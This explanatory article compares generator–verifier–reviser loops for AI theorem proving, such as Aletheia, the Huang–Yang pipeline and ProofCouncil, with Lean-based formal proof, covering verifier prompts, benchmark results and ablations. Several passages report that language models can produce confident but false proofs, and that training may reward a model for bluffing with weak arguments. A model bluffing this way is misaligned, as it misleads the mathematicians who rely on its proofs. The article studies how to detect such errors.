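# Generator–verifier–reviser loops for mathematical proof, and how they differ from formal-proof systems

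## What is a mathematical proof, and who or what can check it?

A generator–verifier–reviser loop uses language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, to prove mathematical theorems. One agent, the generator, writes a proof in ordinary mathematical prose. Another, the verifier, lists the errors, and a reviser repairs them. The cycle repeats until the verifier approves the proof or the budget runs out. Formal-proof systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof instead write proofs in an artificial language with rules so exact that a computer program with no AI in it can check every step.

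Both kinds of system end with something approving a proof, and people in the field call both approvals "verification", but they establish different things. The central question about these systems is how much each approval is worth, and answering it takes some background on what a proof is.

### Proof in prose

For every odd integer n, 8 divides n² − 1. This holds for 3, 5 and 7, which give 8, 24 and 48, but checking cases can't prove it because there are infinitely many odd integers. A school handout, *Odd Squares Minus One Are Divisible by Eight* (2023), gives the usual proof as follows.

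Since n is odd, n = 2k + 1 for some integer k. Multiplying out,

n² − 1 = (2k + 1)² − 1 = 4k² + 4k = 4k(k + 1).

Either k or k + 1 is even, so k(k + 1) is a multiple of 2, and therefore 4k(k + 1) is a multiple of 8.

The handout spreads the algebra over six numbered steps for readers who are still learning to multiply out brackets. A research paper would probably just state the result. Every prose proof omits steps that the writer expects the reader to supply, and how much the writer may omit depends on the reader. The text counts as a proof because a trained reader could fill in the missing steps behind any line.

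Usually this works, but sometimes a writer skips a step that doesn't hold. In the slides *Lean*, the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura describes a small gap that Terence Tao found in one of his own papers. One step needed n − 3 > 0, but the assumptions gave only n > 2, which allows n = 3. Tao noticed the gap while translating the proof into a formal language, because the software could not complete that step. He then added a footnote to the published paper.

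### Formal proof

About a century ago, David Hilbert defined proof in a way that leaves no steps for the reader to fill in. In the version given in *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026), a proof is a list of formal statements A₁, …, Aₙ in which every Aᵢ either belongs to a fixed set of axioms or follows from two earlier statements, some Aⱼ and "Aⱼ implies Aᵢ". The last statement is the theorem.

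Checking such a list doesn't require understanding what it is about. The checker looks for each line among the axioms and, if it isn't there, searches the earlier lines for a matching pair. A computer program can do this, and the search always ends.

Finding the list is much harder than checking it, and writing one out by hand is so tedious that, as far as Nesterov knows, no mathematician has ever tried to submit an article with proofs in Hilbert's system. Mathematicians adopted the definition as the official one but kept writing their proofs in prose. According to the textbook for Lean, a piece of proof-checking software, logicians in the twentieth century found that most if not all conventional methods of proof can be reduced to a small set of axioms and rules. So a correct prose proof should in principle have a formal counterpart, even if nobody has written it.

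The theorem about odd squares does have one. Metamath's *Theorem sqoddm1div8z* (2021) proves it in 12 lines, in a system close in spirit to Hilbert's. Each line names the rule or earlier theorem that justifies it and the lines to which that rule applies. The prose argument is still recognisable:

- Line 2 states that an odd N equals 2k + 1 for some integer k.
- Line 4 states that (N² − 1)/8 then equals k(k + 1)/2.
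- Line 6 states that k(k + 1)/2 is an integer.
- Line 11 states that if there is such a k, then (N² − 1)/8 is an integer.
- Line 12 combines lines 2 and 11, by a version of Hilbert's rule, to reach the conclusion.

The proof is only twelve lines long because it cites earlier theorems, each with its own formal proof. The page also lists the more than sixty axioms that all these proofs ultimately depend on, including one that says the order of addition doesn't matter.

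### Lean, its kernel and Mathlib

A proof assistant is software for writing and checking formal proofs. Of the many that exist, Lean is the most popular among mathematicians, according to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. De Moura introduced it in 2013 while at Microsoft, which agreed to make it open source. Lean is not itself an AI system, as Rothgang notes in *Introduction to Mathlib*, although people often mistake it for one. Both people and AI systems can write Lean code.

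Lean users rarely write out every elementary step of a proof. Instead, they give commands called tactics, for example to simplify an expression or finish routine arithmetic. Each tactic is a program that constructs the detailed proof. The result then goes to the kernel, the small part of Lean that makes the final check and, in the words of the Lean reference manual, "does nothing other than check proof terms". Tactics are complicated and have bugs, but the kernel should reject any bad proof that a faulty tactic produces. A bug in the kernel would be more serious, because Lean could then accept an invalid proof.

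Mathlib is Lean's main shared library of definitions and proved theorems. Volunteers began it in 2017, and Hales reports that by October 2026 it held nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in 2.5 million lines of code. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) reports that it covers most undergraduate mathematics and a good part of graduate mathematics, but only selected research topics. Anyone proving a new theorem can cite whatever is in the library, but someone must first write any definitions it lacks.

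Mathlib contains the theorem about odd squares, under the name `Int.eight_dvd_sq_sub_one_of_odd`. With a shorter name, the letter n for the odd integer, and the proof left blank, the statement looks like this:

```
import Mathlib

theorem odd_square {n : ℤ} (hn : Odd n) : 8 ∣ n ^ 2 - 1 := by
  sorry
```

The part in curly brackets introduces an integer n. The part in round brackets is the assumption that n is odd, labelled `hn`. The claim follows the colon, and its vertical bar means "divides". The proof belongs after `:= by`, where the word `sorry` is a placeholder for it.

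In Lean, `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof. It lets someone outline a long argument and fill in the pieces later. It uses an axiom from which anything can be proved, so, according to the Lean manual, a finished proof should not contain `sorry`.

Until recently, formal proofs were rare because formalisation, or translating ordinary mathematics into a formal language, took so much work. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years by Hales's account. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines of Lean that its AI had written in 11 days.

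### Language models, agents and harnesses

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, one small piece at a time. Its developers fit billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to an enormous body of writing. The model can produce a proof this way, often a correct and original one. It can also produce text that has the tone and layout of a proof but contains a false step, and that text may sound as confident as a correct proof.

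An agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps, often with tools such as web search or code execution. The harness is the surrounding program, together with the written instructions, or prompts, that it sends to the model. It controls which agent runs when, what input each agent receives, and when the process stops. In a generator–verifier–reviser loop, all three agents may be the same base model under different prompts. The system's score therefore depends on the base model as well as the harness, and a weak harness with a new model can easily outscore a clever harness with last year's model.

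In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt gets a numerical score, called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This works best where a program can compute the score. *AI for Mathematics* (Ju and Dong, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a project that wrote graphs (networks of points and lines) as strings of 0s and 1s and used reinforcement learning to search for graphs that refute published conjectures. A computer can test whether a graph refutes a conjecture. Testing whether three pages of prose prove a theorem is a different kind of problem, so anyone who wants to train a model to write prose proofs first needs a way to score them.

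### Why a right answer is not enough

A simple way to test a model's mathematics is to compare its final answer with an answer key, but this doesn't test the reasoning. Suppose the question is whether n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39. A model that tries the first ten cases and guesses "yes" is right. If the range extends to 40, the same method still gives "yes", which is wrong because 40² + 40 + 41 = 41².

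Older models, at least, did take such shortcuts. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites an earlier study in which answers were correct about 16 percentage points more often than the step-by-step reasoning that led to them. In the paper's own experiments, models did very well when they only had to guess whether a given proof was correct, but significantly worse when they had to justify the verdict in detail. The size of these gaps may be quite different in the newest models, but a correct answer still doesn't show that the reasoning behind it was sound.

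Much of mathematics has no final answer to compare anyway. The task is "prove that…", and the proof is the whole product. Two student competitions of this kind serve as standard tests for AI systems:

- **The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO)** is a yearly contest for secondary-school students, with national teams of up to six. Contestants get six problems over two days, four and a half hours a day. Each problem carries 7 points, for a maximum of 42.
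- **The William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition** is a yearly contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. It has twelve problems in two three-hour sessions, at 10 points each, for a maximum of 120.

In both, graders mark the written argument, and an answer without one earns little credit. Both also set new problems every year, so a model tested soon after their release cannot have been trained on the solutions.

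Expert graders, though, are scarce and hard to replace. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) considered building a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, from proof tasks, but dropped the idea. The strongest language models judged correctness well but cost too much to run at that scale. The cheaper models it tested were either too inaccurate or biased towards the proofs of particular models. The benchmark went back to using problems with a final answer.

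The shortage is worse outside the contests. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, which took its models about three hours each on average, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Human referees often spend months on one paper. Around 45% of the 722 came with some Lean code, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports, and three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

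### Two kinds of approval

When a verifier in a loop approves a prose proof, a language model has read the text and reported no error. This is the same general kind of evidence as a referee's report. Its strength depends on how often that verifier approves wrong proofs, which has to be measured. An advantage of this approach is that the verifier reads the same argument that people will read, about the theorem as the mathematician stated it.

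A kernel's approval means that a fixed program has found that every step follows from the axioms by the rules, without relying on a reader's judgement. But the guarantee applies to the formal statement, and the Lean manual separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. Xena gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement as written is false. Lean still compiles it because it is well formed. Anyone who tried to prove this statement would soon discover the mistake. But if a mistake left the statement true and easier to prove than the intended theorem, the kernel could accept a proof without exposing the mistake.

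When an AI translates a written proof into Lean, it may change the argument. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) stresses that, in that case, the Lean kernel's acceptance of the translation does not show that the original was correct.

Neither approval shows a person why the theorem is true. Benjamin Friedman, the mathematician who wrote the Proofs and Prompts essay, believes results that have passed Lean's check but regards that belief as basically an appeal to authority. For Friedman, knowing that one of OpenAI's theorems is true still requires studying the proof and becoming personally convinced.

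## How does a generator–verifier–reviser loop work?

In February 2026 Google DeepMind announced Aletheia, a mathematics research agent built from a generator, a verifier and a reviser. It takes a problem in ordinary mathematical language and returns either a prose proof or nothing. It runs on Gemini Deep Think, a version of Google's Gemini model that explores several ideas in parallel before it answers.

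### Aletheia's three routes

The generator reads the problem and writes a candidate solution. The verifier reads the candidate and chooses one of three routes, which Luong and Mirrokni (2026), in *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think*, show as a flowchart:

- If the solution is correct, it becomes the final output.
- If it needs minor fixes, it goes to the reviser, and the repaired version returns to the verifier.
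- If it is critically flawed, the generator starts again.

The agents carry on until the verifier approves a solution or the attempts reach a preset limit, according to Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*. In pseudocode:

```
draft = Generator(problem)
repeat up to LIMIT times:
    verdict, report = Verifier(problem, draft)
    if verdict is "correct":
        return draft
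    if verdict is "minor fixes needed":
        draft = Reviser(problem, draft, report)
    if verdict is "critically flawed":
        draft = Generator(problem)
return "No solution found"
```

The reviser has no power to approve anything. A repaired draft has to get past the verifier just as a new one does.

The number of rounds depends on the verifier's verdicts, so nobody can know in advance how much computation a run will need. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran Aletheia on FirstProof, ten research-level questions that a group of mathematicians released in February 2026. Problem 7 took about ten times as much computation as anything they had seen before. The generator needed far more computation to produce a candidate, and the candidate then needed more rounds to pass the verifier.

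The pseudocode shows roughly as much as DeepMind has disclosed about the loop. Feng and colleagues write that each of the three agents consists of several calls to a Gemini base model, but they don't say how many calls or how they fit together. They also don't give the agents' prompts or the value of the limit. They don't say whether a generator that starts again can see the failed draft, so the pseudocode includes only the minimum inputs each agent needs. The FirstProof costs are given only as multiples of the cost of an earlier Aletheia solution. With this information, an outsider could build a loop with the same structure but couldn't reproduce Aletheia.

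### The Huang–Yang pipeline

Huang and Yang (2025) published the code and main prompts for an earlier system of the same kind, described in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*. They wrote it for the International Mathematical Olympiad, and it solved five of the six problems from 2025. The harness works with different base models, and they ran it with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. Each run uses one model for every role, and the "solver" is both generator and reviser.

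The pipeline has six steps:

1. The solver writes a first solution.
2. The solver reviews its own solution and tries to improve it.
3. The verifier checks the solution and writes a bug report.
4. Optionally, the model goes through the bug report and deletes any complaint that is mistaken.
5. The solver corrects the solution using the report, and the process returns to step 3.
6. The pipeline accepts or rejects the solution.

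In the prompt for step 1, Huang and Yang tell the solver that a correct answer reached by flawed reasoning counts as a failure. A solver that can't find a complete solution must not invent one that only looks complete. It should present the significant partial results it can prove, such as a key lemma or one case of a proof by cases. It must also keep commentary and failed attempts out of the detailed proof, so that the verifier gets a clean text.

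These instructions don't produce good proofs by themselves. Huang and Yang sampled some of the first drafts and found the overall quality "pretty low". They saw noticeable improvement after step 2, which comes before verification.

Step 4 exists because verifiers also flag correct steps. Without it, the solver might damage a correct proof while trying to respond to a bad report. If the solver still rejects an item after the review, Huang and Yang encourage it to rewrite the passage so that the misunderstanding is less likely to recur. They compare this to peer review, where an author often does best to clarify a paragraph that a referee has misread.

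### The verifier's instructions

Huang and Yang's verifier prompt tells the model to act as a meticulous grader for an Olympiad-level exam. The model must check the solution step by step, sort each fault into one of two classes, and judge the solution correct only if every step is rigorously justified.

| | Critical error | Justification gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meaning | A step that breaks the logical chain, through a fallacy or a false statement | A step whose conclusion may be true but whose argument is incomplete |
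| Example in the prompt | Concluding A − C > B − D from A > B and C > D | Swapping a limit and an integral without showing that the swap is valid |
| What the verifier does next | Skips the steps that rely on the error, but still checks any independent parts | Assumes that the conclusion is true and checks everything after it |

The first example is false because 3 > 2 and 5 > 1, but 3 − 5 is less than 2 − 1. Swapping a limit and an integral is often legitimate, so an unexplained swap counts as a gap, not an error.

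The last row of the table affects the quality of the report. If the verifier stopped at the first problem, the solver would have to fix it and resubmit before the verifier could find the next one. Assuming the disputed conclusion lets the verifier find several gaps in one reading. After a critical error, this would waste effort, since the steps that depend on the false statement will probably have to change anyway. But if a proof splits into cases and the error is in the first, the second may still be correct, so the verifier should check it and report the result.

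Huang and Yang distinguish major justification gaps, which can invalidate the whole proof if nobody can fill them, from minor ones. Readers can disagree about whether an argument has a minor gap or is just concise, and Huang and Yang admit that a minor gap "may not even be well defined".

The prompt also forbids the verifier from correcting the errors or filling the gaps it finds: "You must act as a verifier, NOT a solver." Huang and Yang don't explain this rule, but the reason is fairly obvious. A model that is good at mathematics can often see how to complete a faulty step. If it does so while reading, it may approve its own corrected version instead of the proof as written.

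The report begins with a one-sentence verdict and a list of findings. Each finding quotes the faulty passage, so that the solver can locate it, and classifies the fault. A full log of the step-by-step check follows.

### A proof goes through the loop

The theorem that 8 divides n² − 1 for every odd n is short enough to follow all the way round. Suppose the generator produces this draft:

> Let n be an odd integer. Then n = 2k + 1 for some integer k, so n² − 1 = 4k² + 4k = 4k(k + 1). Hence 8 divides n² − 1.

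The algebra is right and so is the conclusion. But the 4 in front shows only that 4 divides n² − 1. To get to 8, the proof needs k(k + 1) to be even, and the draft never mentions this. A verifier that follows Huang and Yang's prompt should write something like:

> The final verdict is that the approach is viable, but the solution contains a Justification Gap in its last step, "Hence 8 divides n² − 1." The previous line writes n² − 1 as 4 times an integer, which establishes divisibility by 4, but the solution gives no reason for the further factor of 2. The earlier steps are correct: the substitution n = 2k + 1 follows from the definition of an odd integer, and the expansion and factorisation contain no errors.

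This report identifies the missing factor and stops. It doesn't explain where the factor comes from, because that would be filling the gap. In Aletheia's terms the draft needs minor fixes, so it goes to the reviser, which adds a sentence:

> Let n be an odd integer. Then n = 2k + 1 for some integer k, so n² − 1 = 4k² + 4k = 4k(k + 1). One of the consecutive integers k and k + 1 is even, so k(k + 1) = 2m for some integer m. Hence n² − 1 = 8m, and 8 divides n² − 1.

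For the second check, the verifier receives the problem and the new text. Huang and Yang's prompt doesn't include the old draft or the first report, so the verifier reads the whole proof again. This time each step has a reason and the report lists no issues. In Aletheia, that approval would end the run.

Small changes to the draft would lead to different reports. If it had said "since k is even, 8 divides 4k(k + 1)", the fault would be a critical error, because k is not even when n = 3, where k = 1. It would be critical even though the theorem is still true and the repair is just as short. If the draft had only checked a few values of n and concluded that the pattern continues, there would be hardly any proof to repair, and the generator might as well start again.

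The complaint about the original gap is also debatable, but it should stand here because the evenness of k(k + 1) is most of what there is to prove. In a long research proof, the review in step 4 could reasonably delete a complaint like this, since a mathematician would supply the missing fact without noticing. Huang and Yang found that their verifier sometimes flags steps "only slightly beyond trivial statements".

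### Why the verifier sees only the finished draft

Current models write a long working text, called thinking tokens, before they answer. A token is a word or part of a word. A model's context is all the text it can use to produce the next token, and when the generator writes the final proof, its context includes its own working. The verifier starts with a new context that contains the problem and the finished draft but none of the generator's working.

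Feng and colleagues designed Aletheia this way because they had observed that the model identified flaws it had missed while writing when they separated the final output from the thinking tokens and added suitable prompts. They suggest that training may reward a model for guessing or bluffing, so that it presents a weak argument with confidence, or that the thinking tokens may mislead the model by appearing to support a wrong solution.

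The second explanation makes sense because a language model produces a likely continuation of whatever text it has. If the context holds thousands of words in favour of a false lemma, "so the lemma holds" becomes a likely continuation whether or not the argument is sound. Without those words, the model has to judge the lemma by what the draft says about it. The paper does not establish which explanation is right, and both could be.

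A separate context also limits the verifier to what a human reader of the published proof would see. In the odd-squares problem, the generator's working may well have shown that k(k + 1) is even, with the draft leaving this out. A verifier with access to the working could count the step as justified even though the draft doesn't justify it.

A new context doesn't give the verifier new knowledge, though. In Huang and Yang's pipeline the solver and the verifier are the same model, so if that model has learned a false version of some theorem, the verifier may well accept it too. Huang and Yang propose that a future version use several different models to write and check solutions together, so that one might catch errors that another misses. Another possibility is to train a model specifically to check proofs.

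### A new reasoning budget at every call

Huang and Yang's second reason for splitting the work into steps was the model's token limit. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 thinking tokens per query. Proving even a trivial fact may take a few thousand, so the budget covers perhaps ten such facts. They judged this too little for a typical Olympiad problem, and they saw the model use almost all of it in step 1 nearly every time.

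Each call gets a new allowance of thinking tokens, so step 2 in effect lets the model continue working from a written copy of its first attempt. Checking also has its own allowance, so it doesn't use up tokens needed to search for a proof. Even if the verifier never finds a fault, a run makes at least seven calls: a first draft, an improvement pass and five checks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, seven calls allow up to about 229,000 thinking tokens.

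This argument depends on the limits of 2025 models. The extra budget should matter less as models become able to think for longer in one call. The argument for a separate context would still apply, and would get stronger if long working texts do mislead the model.

### Five passes before acceptance

Huang and Yang's pipeline accepts a solution only if it passes five checks. A single pass would be weak evidence, because a loop keeps submitting drafts until one gets through. Suppose a verifier misses the fault in a certain kind of wrong proof one time in ten. If the loop submits ten wrong drafts of this kind, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

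If each draft has to pass five times and the readings are independent, the chance that a given wrong draft gets through falls to 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. The chance that at least one of ten wrong drafts gets through is about one in 10,000.

The five readings aren't really independent, because the same model reads the same text each time, so a fault it can't recognise will get past all five. Huang and Yang also ran Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 at a low temperature, which makes a model's output less random and so probably makes the readings more alike. The five readings therefore protect against errors less than this calculation suggests, and Huang and Yang don't measure by how much. They report only their impression from long use that the verifier seldom misses a critical error, and that a few more runs will very likely catch any it does miss.

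The rule can also fail correct proofs. If the verifier wrongly objects to a correct proof one time in ten, the proof passes five independent checks with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. But an objection usually sends the proof back to the solver, which can clarify the passage and try again. The pipeline gives up on a solution only when the verifier reports critical errors or major gaps round after round.

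### Repair or restart

Aletheia has separate routes for small and fundamental faults. Huang and Yang's pipeline sends everything the verifier finds to the same correction step. It restarts only when they begin another independent run of the whole procedure, which they do several times per problem.

Repair takes little computation and keeps whatever is already right. But the reviser has the old draft in its context, so it tends to keep the same approach and is poorly placed to discover that the approach can't work. Problem 6 of the 2025 Olympiad, which defeated the pipeline with all three base models, is an example. It asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a large grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. The solution that Huang and Yang print from Gemini 2.5 Pro assumes that every tile lies entirely to the left or entirely to the right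 of the uncovered squares. But a tile that spans several rows can be to the left of the uncovered square in one row and to the right of it in another. The rest of the argument depends on this assumption, so a reviser could not save it by adding a sentence.

A restart avoids this trap but discards all the work. The verifier's choice between revising and restarting therefore matters, and models can get it wrong. In the FirstProof experiment, Feng and colleagues passed Aletheia's outputs through an extra check, separate from the verifier inside the loop. Their published prompt for this check requires a line-by-line review and a verdict of correct, wrong or fixable. If the verdict is fixable, the model must also write a complete corrected proof in the same call, which Huang and Yang forbid their verifier to do.

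The extra check judged two proofs "fixable" and rewrote both. Human experts accepted one of the new versions but judged the other, a solution to Problem 7, still critically flawed. It relied on a rule about Euler characteristics (numbers that topologists assign to shapes) without establishing the finiteness conditions that the rule requires.

### When the loop returns nothing

A loop can end without an answer if the verifier never approves a draft, whereas a single call to a language model nearly always produces one. DeepMind treats this abstention as a main feature of Aletheia. On four of the ten FirstProof problems, neither of the agent's two runs gave a solution.

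The loop can end without a complete solution in more than one way. Aletheia may print "No solution found" or return nothing before the time limit. On FirstProof's Problem 3, one run produced a proof, but the extra check marked it wrong and Feng and colleagues recorded no output. Huang and Yang's pipeline can reject a solution at step 6, and their solver can also report in its summary that it has only a partial result.

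An abstention gives almost no mathematical information. The statement might be false, or it might be true but too hard for the base model. The loop might even have found a correct proof that the verifier rejected.

Still, it spares the few qualified experts from hunting for the error in a plausible but wrong proof. Feng and colleagues suspect that many researchers would therefore trade some problem-solving power for greater accuracy.

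Conditional accuracy is the share of correct solutions among the problems a system chose to answer, so a system can raise it by answering only the easy ones. Aletheia returned solutions to fewer than 60% of the problems in one set of PhD-level exercises, and its conditional accuracy there means little without that figure. Abstention also depends on how well the verifier catches errors. Each of the two FirstProof runs gave at least one solution that the experts didn't accept.

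### Earlier work and related systems

The loop is a specialised form of an older technique, in which a model produces an output, receives feedback on it and then refines it. Huang and Yang credit this technique to two papers from 2023: *Self-Refine*, by Madaan and colleagues, where the feedback comes from the model itself, and a paper by Kim, Baldi and McAleer on models that carry out computer tasks. Other researchers adapted the idea to the steps of mathematical solutions, and Baldur, a 2023 system, generated and repaired formal proofs. The technique's known weakness was poor feedback, because another round won't help much if a model can't tell what is wrong with its work. This is why Huang and Yang put so much effort into the verifier's prompt and the review of its reports.

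Feng and colleagues name the Huang–Yang pipeline and FullProof as systems with designs similar to Aletheia's. FullProof is an unpublished mathematics system that George Salafatinos built on Gemini. Feng and colleagues learned of it only after they had collected their own results. Bryan, Elek and colleagues (2026), in *The motivic class of the space of genus 0 maps*, used FullProof and Deep Think, without internet access, to help find the proof of a theorem in algebraic geometry. Neither system found the proof unaided, and the mathematicians had to pick out the useful ideas from the AI's solutions to special cases and hint at them in new prompts. They call FullProof's proofs "very accomplished", but their paper doesn't describe how its agents work together.

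Academic teams have since built harnesses on newer models. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, tested three of them in May and June 2026 on ten new research problems: ProofCouncil, from a team based mainly at ETH Zürich; the UCLA Moonshot Harness; and Momus, from Princeton. All three have public source code, but the paper doesn't detail how each divides the work between agents. It concludes that academic harnesses can improve on the mathematics their base models produce, but at a substantial cost. Running the UCLA harness, which uses GPT-5.5 Pro, on the ten problems cost $4,799, compared with a total of $117 for giving each problem to GPT-5.5 Pro in a single prompt.

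## Does a separate verifier improve the proofs, and by how much?

In most published comparisons, a model writes better proofs inside a loop than on its own. The gain was very large for 2025 models and has mostly been smaller for the strongest 2026 models. The verifier's share of the gain is harder to determine, because a loop also gives the model more computation, more attempts and often extra tools.

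### Huang and Yang's comparison

As a baseline, Huang and Yang used scores from MathArena, a project that tests language models on newly released competitions. MathArena had each model write 32 solutions to every problem from the 2025 Olympiad and choose the most promising one for human graders. Even the top models scored slightly under 40% (*MathArena*, 2025).

| Base model | Alone, best of 32 | In the Huang–Yang pipeline |
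| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% | 5 of 6 problems |
| Grok-4 | 21.4% | 5 of 6 problems |
| GPT-5 | 38.1% | 5 of 6 problems |

The baselines include partial credit, so GPT-5's 38.1% is 16 of the 42 points. Five complete solutions are worth 35 points, or 83.3%. (Huang and Yang print 85.7%, which seems to be a slip.)

The baseline already involves some checking, because the model judges its own drafts to choose one, but it doesn't repair them. If each draft has a 1% chance of being a complete proof, a set of 32 drafts contains at least one complete proof only about a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, even a perfect judge would have no complete proof to choose. A loop can take a draft that is nearly right and finish it.

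Huang and Yang didn't give their pipeline and the baseline equal computation, though. A successful run of the pipeline calls the model at least seven times, so five such runs make at least 35 calls, about as many as the baseline, and runs with many repairs make more. Huang and Yang also assigned the score of five out of six themselves, whereas MathArena's graders marked the baselines.

MathArena later tested the pipeline on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the base model, the pipeline scored 94.5%, which would have put it third among the 434 human participants. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone scored 57.7% and ranked 92nd. The contest took place after Huang and Yang had published their code, so they couldn't have tuned their prompts to its problems. But the pipeline probably used far more computation than the model alone, and this test doesn't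 show how much of the gain came from the extra computation.

### Aletheia against Deep Think

Google DeepMind's tests of Aletheia provide more evidence about the role of computation. Deep Think's developers can increase its inference-time compute, the computation it uses on a problem after training. Feng and colleagues ran Deep Think without tools, once per problem at each of many compute levels, and compared its scores with Aletheia's. Human experts graded all the solutions.

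They used two benchmarks. IMO-ProofBench Advanced has 30 problems similar in style and difficulty to the Olympiad's, and DeepMind had used it to prepare for the 2025 contest. FutureMath Basic is an internal set of PhD-level exercises, so outsiders can't repeat that test. The scores in this table are approximate and come from charts that Luong and Mirrokni published.

| | IMO-ProofBench Advanced | FutureMath Basic |
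| --- | --- | --- |
| Deep Think's best score | about 90% | about 38% |
| Aletheia's score, same base model | 93% | about 46% |
| Problems Aletheia answered | 29 of 30 | fewer than 60% |
| Aletheia's conditional accuracy | 96% | above 82% |

With a newer base model, from February 2026, Aletheia reached 95% on IMO-ProofBench Advanced.

Feng and colleagues couldn't set Aletheia's compute exactly, but they report that it beat Deep Think even where Deep Think used more compute. This is the best evidence so far that a loop's benefit comes from more than extra computation. However, the gain was only three percentage points on 30 problems, or about one more problem solved.

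The verifier seems to help more by holding back wrong answers. If Deep Think answered every FutureMath exercise, as a model without a verifier usually does, roughly 60% of its answers were wrong, compared with fewer than 18% of Aletheia's. A mathematician reading the answers would notice that difference much more than the eight-point difference in overall score.

A better base model made a larger difference than the harness. The January 2026 version of Deep Think needed about a hundredth of the compute of the July 2025 version to reach the same score on IMO-ProofBench Advanced. With very high compute and a simple prompt, it also solved Problem 6 of the 2025 Olympiad, which the Huang–Yang pipeline had failed to solve. By then the problem had been public for six months, so it may have been in the newer model's training data.

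### Removing the loop

Feng and colleagues ran an ablation, which removes part of a system to find out what that part contributed. Aletheia had correctly answered 13 questions from a list of open problems posed by Paul Erdős. They gave the same 13 prompts to Deep Think, which solved eight using the same base model and about twice the average compute per problem.

This comparison favors the loop because Feng and colleagues chose the problems that Aletheia had solved. Suppose two identical agents each solve any given problem 60% of the time. If someone keeps only the problems that the first agent solved, the first scores 100% on them and the second about 60%, or roughly eight out of 13, purely because of the selection. A fair test would run Deep Think on all 700 problems that Aletheia attempted, since Deep Think might solve some that Aletheia didn't.

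Four of Deep Think's five failures were on problems where Aletheia had found an existing solution in the literature. There were five such problems among the 13. On the other eight, where Aletheia had worked out an argument itself, Deep Think solved seven. Aletheia can search the web, so if Deep Think had no tools here, as in the benchmark tests, most of the gap may reflect search rather than verification.

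Feng and colleagues ran a similar test on the prompts behind five research papers that their AI had contributed to. Deep Think reproduced the contribution for three of them, using a similar amount of total compute. For a fourth paper, it solved the first prompt but failed on the second, which was far more important. Their AI had also already succeeded on these prompts, so the same objection applies.

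### Checking or more attempts?

FirstProof's second batch, in May and June 2026, avoided this selection problem. Abouzaid and colleagues chose the ten research problems before any of the competing systems had tried them, and ran every system themselves. At least two experts refereed each solution without knowing which system had written it. One system was GPT-5.5 Pro with a single prompt per problem. Another was the ProofCouncil harness, which uses GPT-5.5 Pro as both the author (generator and reviser) and the critic (verifier).

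Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026) report in *ProofCouncil* that the system solved six of nine problems, while the single prompt solved four. On a tenth problem, the system returned nothing because of technical errors. It cost an average of about $350 per problem, compared with $12 for the single prompt. Its costs varied widely: four of the six accepted solutions cost less than $100 each, while a rejected attempt at Problem 4 cost $951.

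For $350, GPT-5.5 Pro could have written about 29 separate solutions. Some of the extra ones might have been right, but someone would have had to find them among the wrong ones. More attempts help little without a way to choose between them, so it is hard to separate the benefit of more attempts from the benefit of checking.

On Problem 3, something other than the verifier may have contributed to ProofCouncil's success. The referees rejected the single-prompt solution and accepted ProofCouncil's, but ProofCouncil's verifier had objected to every version of that proof. The verifier's approval therefore played no part in the success, although its objections may have improved the text. ProofCouncil also lets the author model put questions to a council of other models, and one of them, Claude Opus, suggested a correct direction.

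GPT-5.5 Pro's review of the logs from ProofCouncil's earlier runs gives some support to the value of feedback. According to the review, several problems were solved only after a number of rounds, but the author often got stuck, repeatedly patching the same fault without getting closer to a proof. Schmitt and colleagues treat these findings with caution because they depend on the model's reading of the logs.

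A cleaner experiment would give one base model the same number of tokens in four arrangements:

- a single long attempt
- many independent drafts, from which the model chooses one
- many independent drafts, with a separate verifier to reject bad ones
- the full loop, with repair

If using the verifier's rejections gave better results than the model's own choice, the difference would show the effect of separate checking. Any further improvement in the full loop would show the effect of repair. None of these studies ran all four conditions.

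### Bluffing or a misleading context?

Feng and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why a separate check catches more flaws: training may reward bluffing, or the model's own working may mislead it. These explanations lead to different predictions, so an experiment could help tell them apart.

One could give a verifier the same wrong drafts twice, once alone and once with the generator's working. If the working is misleading, seeing it should make the verifier accept more wrong drafts, even if a different model wrote them. If the problem is bluffing, the working might help the verifier, since it could contain doubts that the finished proof leaves out. Training the generator to admit failure should then also remove much of the benefit of a separate check. Both explanations could be partly right, in which case withholding the working and training the generator to admit failure would each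 help a little.

ProofCouncil provides a small piece of evidence. Its verifier normally has access to earlier drafts and its own reports on them, and the harness clears this history every three rounds. Before the harness returns a proof as a solution, a verifier without any history must also accept it. On Problem 10, the verifier with a history accepted the proof in seven rounds, and the one without a history rejected it every time. The human referees later judged the proof incomplete.

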